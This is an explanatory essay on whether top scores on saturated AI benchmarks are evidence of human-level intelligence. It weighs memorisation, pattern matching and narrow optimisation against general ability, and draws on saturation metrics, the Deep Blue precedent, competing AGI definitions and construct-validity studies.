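# Does a saturated benchmark show human-level intelligence? Memorisation, pattern matching and narrow optimisation as rival explanations

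## What a saturated benchmark is, and the argument from it to human-level intelligence

Researchers measure artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for marking the answers, so that a system's score can be compared with those of other systems and sometimes of people. AI systems have now reached the top of many benchmarks, including some designed to be hard for machines, such as MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and the first version of ARC-AGI (unfamiliar visual puzzles). People still disagree about what a top score is evidence of. It may show that the system has something like the general ability a person would need to score so well. But the system may also have memorised the answers or learned surface patterns that happen to go with correct answers, or its developers may have trained it so hard on that kind of task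 that it is good at little else.

### Models, scores and baselines

Most of the systems in question are large language models. These are neural networks, in effect mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and work through problems. Much of the training text comes from the public internet, where many benchmarks are also published with their answers. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out set, meaning test items that they show to neither developers nor the public, so that nobody can train a system on them.

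A score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. It measures the model together with its harness, the software around the model during the test. The harness controls what the model sees, what it can remember from one step to the next, and whether it can run code or try again, so the same model can score differently in two harnesses. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The conditions matter as much as the number, because physicists with a day for each question and online volunteers with ten minutes would produce quite different baselines for the same test.

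### When a benchmark counts as saturated

People use the word "saturated" loosely, for a test on which machines have caught up with people, one on which they get nearly everything right, or one on which scores have merely stopped rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines the word precisely and applies the definition to 60 widely used text-only benchmarks. Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

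To put a number on this, Akhtar and colleagues take the five best scores on a benchmark, s₁ (the highest) down to s₅, written as fractions. They then estimate how far each score could wobble by luck, given that the test has only n questions:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

The textbook formula for this standard error divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n instead, so that a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions do not dominate the comparison. They then combine the standard errors of the first and fifth scores into the standard error of the gap between them, SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² ), and divide the gap by it to get R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They class an index of 0.7 or above as high saturation and 0.9 or above as very high.

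For example, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The gap of 0.01 has an error of 0.034, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. The index depends heavily on the choice of √n. With the textbook formula, the same five scores give a low index of about 0.14. In the paper's test of this choice across all 60 benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five bands, which run from very low to very high. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

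| Benchmark | What it contains | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | mixed tasks, regularly refreshed | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common errors | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions from many fields | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

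Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These 29 have not necessarily been solved, because the formula uses the best score so far in place of the benchmark's ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its leading models score only about 79%, which the study attributes to stagnation. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) gave the first ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark whose stagnation ended with a breakthrough in how models work.

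Saturation is also different from human parity. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately left human baselines out of their definition, because these are often missing or measured inconsistently. Models may all beat the human score on a test and still differ clearly from one another, in which case the test is not saturated. Models' scores may also bunch together on a test that no people have taken, which leaves no human score to compare them with.

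Age and number of questions were the steadiest predictors of saturation in a statistical model that included all the properties. But the share of saturated benchmarks rises only from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, a trend that is not statistically significant. Part of the link between long tests and low saturation also follows from the formula for the index, which includes the number of questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less prone to saturation than others of similar age. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more prone to it than those with free answers.

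The finding most relevant to memorisation is that benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. If that is right, scores converge even where models cannot have seen the questions, perhaps because developers keep optimising for a format they know well. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is a very small sample, and the authors say their data do not identify the cause. They also treat saturation as neutral in itself. Where a test measures the ability it claims to measure, scores clustered at the ceiling may mean that the models have mastered the task. However, 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers in the key or overlap with training data.

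### From the score to the ability

Mastery of a task is still some way from human-level intelligence. The argument that gets from one to the other runs like this:

1. The system scores at the ceiling of the benchmark.
2. People who score that well have a certain general ability.
3. The same ability is the best explanation of the system's score.
4. So the system has that ability.

This is an inference to the best explanation, the kind a teacher makes when she concludes from a good examination result that a pupil understands the subject. Someone can dispute premise 1 by pointing to a generous harness or a faulty answer key, and premise 2 by asking which people took the test and what exactly "general ability" means. Someone who attributes the score to memorisation, pattern matching or narrow optimisation can accept both of those premises but disputes premise 3.

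If the system memorised the test, its score reflects recall of answers, or near copies of them, from its training data. If it relied on pattern matching, it may never have seen the question, but it has learned that certain wordings or layouts tend to go with certain answers. It then fails when someone changes the problem so that the cue no longer goes with the right answer. If it was narrowly optimised, it has a real skill that would work on new questions of the same kind but lacks comparable skill elsewhere, so the objection is to calling its ability general. This last explanation also shows why premise 2 can be true of people and still be a poor guide to machines. A person has limited time and memory and cannot practise on a million variants of one puzzle, so in people a very high score tends to come with wider ability.

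These explanations compete with general ability, but they can also combine. A model might recall a fifth of the answers, get another tenth from cues in the wording and get the rest through heavy training on similar problems. An experiment showing that memorisation doesn't explain the whole score would then leave most of it unexplained, and it would be wrong to attribute the remainder to general ability by default. General ability might also explain part of the score, so it is more useful to ask how far a result should shift one's confidence than whether it proves the case.

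### How much a pass should shift the odds

According to probability theory, the odds one should give to general ability after the system passes the test are the odds one gave before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the system would pass if it had the general ability, divided by the probability that it would pass if it did not and one of the rival explanations were true.

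Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability that a system has general ability is 20% before testing, or odds of 1 to 4. On an old, public test, a system with general ability passes with probability 0.9, and one that relies on memorisation, cues or narrow training instead passes with probability 0.6. A pass therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 1.5 to 4, and raises the probability from 20% to 27%. On a new test of an unfamiliar kind, both kinds of system are less likely to pass, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05. A pass on this test multiplies the original odds by 10, to 10 to 4, and raises the probability from 20% to 71%.

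So passing the harder test is far stronger evidence of the ability, even though a capable system is less likely to pass it, because an incapable system would hardly ever pass. Failing the old test is useful evidence against the ability. The probability of failing is 0.1 with the ability and 0.4 without it, so a failure would cut the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

Ten old tests with a ratio of 1.5 each would lift the odds to about 14 to 1 if their results were independent of one another, but they rarely are. If a model's training data contain the answers to one well-known public test, they probably contain the answers to several others, and a developer who trains a model for one mathematics exam also prepares it for similar ones. If passing the first test guaranteed passing the rest whichever explanation were true, ten passes would carry no more weight than one. A long list of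 saturated benchmarks can therefore persuade some people and not others, even though they agree on the scores, because they disagree about how easily a system without general ability could have got them.

### Chess as a precedent

Chess once held the place that hard mathematics and puzzle benchmarks hold now. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were among the founders of AI research, suggested in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) quotes a later passage in which Newell explained that psychologists had already found that chess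 involves reasoning, search and complex processes of perception and memory. Many people took it for granted that a machine would need the same things. That assumption is premise 2, and it leads readily to premise 3.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how they built it in *Deep Blue*. The machine searched through sequences of moves and replies from the current position, scored the position at the end of each sequence, and chose the move that left it best off against the opponent's strongest replies. It used 480 chips designed only for chess and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put the human rate at two positions a second. The scoring used more than 8,000 features of a position, such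 as the safety of the king. The team spent most of the time between Kasparov's win in 1996 and the rematch improving the scoring, partly to repair faults that Kasparov's play had exposed.

Deep Blue took its first few moves from an opening book, which *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (Korf, 1997) describes as a rote table of moves. Its team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from Kasparov, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) records that none of that special preparation came up in the 1997 games. Deep Blue thus combined some stored answers with a great deal of skill that its builders had engineered for chess and, in part, for Kasparov. Chollet argues that chess does draw on general abilities in people, but that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general", and that a machine can take shortcuts that have nothing to do with human thought. The match therefore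 refuted premise 3 but not premise 2.

Observers at the time disagreed about why the win fell short of intelligence. Many said that Deep Blue only searched blindly through millions of moves. The computer scientist Drew McDermott rejected this reason in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He argued that a brain is also made of small operations, none of them intelligent alone, and that any working machine intelligence will look just as blind from close up. He thought Deep Blue fell short because its abilities were too narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up, and it could not hold a conversation about the game it had just won. McDermott's reason is stronger because anyone could check it by giving the machine something else to do, whereas the complaint about blind search would rule out every possible machine in advance.

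Critics can fairly be suspected of changing the test each time a machine passes it. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes a near-consensus after Deep Blue's match that chess could not have needed intelligence, since a simple search and a large database were enough, and treats this as an example of AI's moving goalposts. The charge is fair against anyone who had named chess as the decisive test and then withdrew it. It does not apply to the claim that Deep Blue could only play chess, which was already true before the match. The opposite error is to count every such win as a first step towards general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), traces the criticism of this "first-step fallacy" to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared the fallacy to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards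 the moon.

Deep Blue's builders designed its chips for chess, so nobody needed an experiment to show that it was narrow. Language models are harder to judge. One that does well at mathematics can also write a program, translate a letter and discuss the proof it has just given, which is much of the breadth that McDermott found missing in 1997. But its training data may have included many examples of each of these tasks.

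## What "human-level intelligence" can mean

Language models already have enough breadth to count as human-level intelligence under some definitions, but fall well short under others. People usually call an AI system with human-level intelligence artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and they use the term in several incompatible senses. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper applied five families of definition to the same facts about the systems. The claim held under definitions that look only at task performance and failed under three others. Under an economic definition, it could not be settled without evidence that AI had replaced workers. These results are one author's judgments, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

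### Breadth, depth, reliability and learning speed

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in how they treat four qualities. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, and depth is how well it does them. Reliability is how often it succeeds at a task it can do. Learning speed is how little practice it needs to learn a new task.

A pocket calculator has great depth and near-perfect reliability in arithmetic, but no breadth and no ability to learn. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A savant who can name the weekday of any date in history but needs help with shopping and travel is a harder case. He would outscore almost everyone on a test of calendar dates, and that score would badly mislead anyone who used it to infer his other abilities. He can still speak, recognise faces and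 learn new routines, so he has far more breadth than the calculator.

The hardest case for benchmarks is a system that has the breadth and depth to get top marks in every exam subject but cannot learn on the job. By the next morning, it has forgotten everything its employer taught it. A new graduate with worse marks might be more useful within a month. Most exams would not reveal the problem, because their questions do not depend on what happened the day before.

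A single percentage can also hide poor reliability. If a system gets each step of a job right 98% of the time, it will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 67% of the time, and a 50-step job 36% of the time, assuming the steps are independent and it never catches its own errors.

### Goals, learning and paid work

In 2007 the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled some 70 existing definitions down to one sentence, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter also wrote it as a formula:

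Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and an environment's weight halves with each extra bit. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of V over every environment that a computer could simulate. The calculator scores almost nothing because it can act in almost none of these environments. The exam expert loses reward in those where success depends on remembering something it learned much earlier.

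Nobody can compute this sum exactly, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. A person's score is also unknown, so "human-level" does not correspond to a known number on this measure. A saturated benchmark is evidence about only a few of the sum's infinitely many terms. Success on many dissimilar benchmarks is better evidence of a high total, but the strength of that evidence still depends on how well the benchmarks represent the other environments.

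The formula also gives a skill the same credit however the agent acquired it. Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems both score 90% on a set of puzzles, one after three examples and the other after three million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but their scores don't show the difference. A benchmark can measure intelligence in this sense only if its tasks are new to the system and someone records how much practice or exploration the system needed. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the idea of AGI before companies took it up, similarly says that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first.

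OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't require the systems to learn in any particular way. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) compares this definition with the results of Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. Neither figure shows whether Astra outperforms office workers, who might score higher or lower on the same tasks. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the tasks represent "most" paid work, which could be measured by occupations, hours or wages. Whether the exam expert would qualify depends on how much of that work people have to learn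 as they go.

### Profiles of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, it adapts tests that psychologists have developed over a century to separate one mental ability from another. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived largely from studying which test scores rise and fall together. Ten broad abilities are worth 10% each, and a system must score the full 100% to count as AGI.

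Each broad ability breaks down into narrower ones with sample tasks. For long-term memory storage, one task is to summarise the ending of a draft novel that the user showed the system the day before. An evaluator decides whether the system can do each kind of task, using whatever tests are best at the time, and should reword questions in case the developer trained the system on them. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models this way:

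| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

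A saturated benchmark can add little to this total. The mathematics tasks stop at calculus and GPT-5 already has full marks for them, so a later model could solve every known research problem without gaining any marks for mathematics. The pocket calculator could get at most 3%, for arithmetic and speed with numbers. The exam expert could in principle reach 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use a nearly identical case to warn against relying on the total. They say that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

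*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the average so that strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in another. It uses generalised means, a family of averages that runs from the ordinary one to versions in which the lowest scores dominate. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its whole score zero. Averaged over a range of such means, GPT-5 gets about 24%, less than half its score under the ordinary average, and the drop is due entirely to how the scores are combined.

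Individual grades are open to dispute too. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for adaptation, which they illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting test. The person taking it must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and notice when the rule changes. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 completed six rules in every run of an easy version, with about 83% of its sorts correct. A zero therefore looks too harsh, though the set-ups may have differed and adaptation is worth only one point of the hundred. On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for newer models.

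Some critics think the whole checklist measures the wrong things. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-5 lacks something most people have, and compares it to a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. The post admits that nobody has defined this quality precisely, and until someone does, nobody can test for it. Still, the example suggests that social judgement deserves more weight than Hendrycks and colleagues give it.

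Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework grades performance and generality separately. According to Aguilera Briones, it put the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and no public system had reached the next, "Competent AGI", which is closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Competent AGI requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A saturated benchmark could show that a system performs at that level, or far above it, on one kind of task, but not across a wide range of tasks.

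The later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, including Legg), lists ten faculties, including learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). Evaluators would test each faculty with several private tasks in different formats, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A single benchmark could measure at most part of one faculty. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not yet sufficient for this evaluation, because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

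The two profile methods could disagree about an exam expert with a notebook. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so a system that writes notes and reads them back might pass for one that learns. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They say that using a long prompt in place of memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If so, longer tests should distinguish note-taking from learning, and it would be hard to dismiss the notebook as a trick if it still worked after several months on the job.

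### Which humans?

"Human-level" could refer to an average person, an expert, the best person alive or humanity as a whole. Suppose a system scores 70% on a test where average adults get 50%, specialists 80% and the best specialist 95%, while a team that divides the questions by specialty gets 99%. The system has beaten average adults but not the specialists or the team, so whether AI has beaten humans on this test depends on which humans are meant.

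DeepMind's two proposals compare systems with different groups of people. The Levels framework uses adults skilled at the task. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. A system could easily beat the median of that sample at drafting a contract and still lose to nearly every lawyer. Hendrycks and colleagues reject comparison with the combined knowledge of all educated people, but their standard is also high, because a score of 100% represents mastery of everything on their list, which a college degree does not guarantee.

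Even the average person is hard to define. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties shows significant weaknesses. But if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, about one in eleven would be. Either way, most people would have significant weaknesses by this standard. A system that cleared all ten medians would perform more evenly than the great majority of people in the sample.

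### OpenAI's claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the press briefing that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

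He did not say which definition. At the briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. It once did, under an October 2025 agreement described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025). The agreement required an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI before it affected Microsoft's rights, and the panel would have needed a definition it could apply.

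Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier, and at best "an irrelevant marketing term". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus offered a ten-point definition and said he thought Astra met one or two of the points.

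In the launch's most striking result, Astra scored 99.9% on the third version of ARC-AGI, the benchmark that comes closest to testing Chollet's definition. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said saturating it does not prove AGI. The published scores on office tasks do not settle whether Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's own charter. Marcus's complaint therefore applies to Brockman as well, because a claim that fits the last model, this one or the next cannot be checked against any of them.

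### Moving goalposts

Supporters of such claims often reply that critics would reject any evidence. The Scientific American article lists the tests that machines have passed since Deep Blue, and cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people start to see each ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. It was the best-known standard for machine intelligence for decades, but when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025, the result barely made the news.

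The usual defence is that the old tests were poor proxies for what people wanted to know. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) put this well in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, although they believe that AGI arrived with the chatbots of 2023. For example, they point out that developers often tune models closely to the types of question in law exams, and that the models that passed were not fit to practise law. They base their own case on breadth, because the 2023 chatbots could attempt almost any task that someone could describe in words, including tasks nobody had trained them for.

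They also suggest a way to tell fair revisions from unfair ones. Critics should improve a test that is too easy to pass without the ability it is meant to measure, they say, but should not also demand that a system work in a particular way inside, whatever it can do. This seems right, but a critic could go on improving the test after every pass. It is fairer to say beforehand which result would be convincing, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their score of 100%.

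The standard for human-level intelligence has also shifted in both directions. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or consciousness, which is a much higher standard than the original idea of generality. Musser thinks the leading AI companies have been trying to erase the distinction between human and machine.

### Generality in place of intelligence

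Dhar and colleagues propose asking how general models are instead of whether they are intelligent. They define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn at random from a stated range of tasks. This definition doesn't require a fixed list of tasks that reveal intelligence, or a hidden quality called intelligence that explains the scores. As evidence against intelligence tests, they show that models that do better on ARC-AGI do not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This evidence is weak, because people may prefer an answer for its style.

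An average can also conceal where a model fails, as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge. One model might miss only the hardest tasks and another only trivial ones, with the same average. They therefore add a second measure, the inverse of how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.2. The more capable model gets the lower generality score, so the score means little unless it is reported with the level of difficulty.

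The proposal makes people state which tasks they have in mind, and once they have, "general" is easier to check than "intelligent". But somebody still has to choose the tasks, and a claim about human level requires people to attempt them. Dhar and colleagues also argue that a single underlying ability is an unnecessary assumption. Their main illustration is a thought experiment about robots that play handball, badminton and polo, in which they stipulate that no shared athletic ability could serve all three sports. Finding out whether one ability underlies the scores of real AI systems requires data.

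## Whether benchmarks measure one general ability

We need to know what each test measures before we can ask whether one ability underlies many scores. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or mathematical skill, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct its makers say it measures. The classic statement of the idea is Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Psychologists needed the idea for qualities such as personality, where there is no independent standard to check a test against.

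### Checking what a test measures

Scores on tests of the same construct should correlate, which is called convergent validity. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics as an example. If MATH, a set of competition problems, and the much harder FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that beats the average on one should beat the average on the other. Scores on tests of different constructs should correlate less, which is called discriminant validity. If MATH scores correlated as strongly with scores on a history quiz as with FrontierMath scores, they would not be evidence of a specifically mathematical skill.

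A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict performance outside the benchmark. For example, a programming benchmark has it if the models with the highest scores also fix the most bugs in a company's real software. This check matters because leaked answers can also make scores on two tests agree, and those scores would then predict very little.

A test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. A bar exam does not test whether candidates can remember things from one week to the next, because nearly all people can, so a machine that lacked this ability could still pass. Psychologists trust IQ tests partly because scores correlate with school results and job performance, but those correlations were found in people and may not hold for machines. The *ADELE technical blog* makes a similar point about children and adults, who take different tests.

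Exam questions can also happen to avoid language models' weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how it would do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Examiners also have little reason to ask people the same question in several wordings, but a small change of wording can alter a model's answer.

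### How benchmark makers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences for papers that introduced or substantially revised a language model benchmark. GPT-4o mini filtered the results, then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its makers concluded.

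About 78% of the papers defined the ability or quality they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four papers in ten gave a definition that specialists widely accept. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

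A higher score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, need not mean that a model reasons better. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but its makers also presented it as a way to probe "informal reasoning". The problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well, so a model could raise its score by getting better at either of those.

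### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 testing capabilities such as reasoning and 39 testing safety qualities such as refusing harmful requests. They gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

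The researchers tested convergence by checking whether benchmarks with the same label put the models in a similar order. They measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They tested discrimination by checking whether benchmarks with different labels agreed less. They also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, first assuming one ability behind a pair of benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. If assuming two abilities does not improve the predictions, the benchmarks probably do not measure different things.

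Safety benchmarks often failed the convergence test. Pairs that shared the label "bias", "refusal" or "safety detection" frequently had correlations near or below zero. Each benchmark could still be sound, since these labels may cover several different qualities. Capability benchmarks converged well but failed to discriminate. Apart from summarisation, they correlated about as strongly with benchmarks under other labels as with those under their own. Treating knowledge and reasoning as two abilities instead of one improved predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) was 0.062.

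Among benchmarks labelled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label. For example, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests marked by another language model. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect skill at a particular format.

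Desai and colleagues also found that some individual benchmarks were mislabelled. BBQ, a bias benchmark, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, when the passage says only that a man and a woman go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

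The main patterns held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Knowledge and reasoning did not separate, as one would expect if a single ability drove both. But Desai and colleagues did not control for the general tendency of some models to do better at everything, so their results cannot show whether that tendency hides a more specific skill.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that one general ability contributes to all of them. The simplest version of this model is:

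score = loading × general ability + specific part

Scores and abilities are given in standard deviations above or below the average across models. A test's loading is how strongly its scores correlate with general ability. The specific part covers luck and any skill particular to that test. The table uses invented numbers for a model with a general ability of 1.5.

| Test | Loading | Loading × ability | Specific part | Score | Variance due to general ability |
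|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 1.35 | +0.20 | 1.55 | 81% |
| Programming | 0.8 | 1.20 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 64% |
| Law | 0.6 | 0.90 | +0.50 | 1.40 | 36% |

The last column is the square of each loading and averages about 60%. Multiplying two tests' loadings gives their expected correlation, so mathematics and programming should correlate at 0.72 and programming and law at 0.48. To find the general factor, researchers work in the other direction, starting with the correlations and looking for the loadings that best reproduce them.

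People's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and a general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found stronger correlations among language models' scores. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on every pair of 12 tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

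Part of the difference comes from the tests. All 12 were verbal, and many had hundreds or thousands of questions, so luck has little effect on the scores. When only the tests with 52 questions or fewer were counted, the mean correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four separate abilities modelled on human ones, such as reasoning and mathematical knowledge. That four-ability model did not fit the data, and they settled on the general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

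None of this shows how the models compare with people. Scores are measured relative to the average model, so a score of 1.5 could be far above or far below an ordinary person's. Researchers have also found general factors in dogs and orangutans, so finding one in models does not show that they have human-level intelligence.

### Size and release date

Language models differ from one another in ways that people do not. Some have a thousand times as many parameters as others, and a model from 2026 is likely to beat one from 2023 at almost any task. Either difference could make scores on unrelated tests rise together.

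Kearns examined how much model size explains the correlation between scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. The mean correlation was 0.64. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and model size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the mean correlation fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it.

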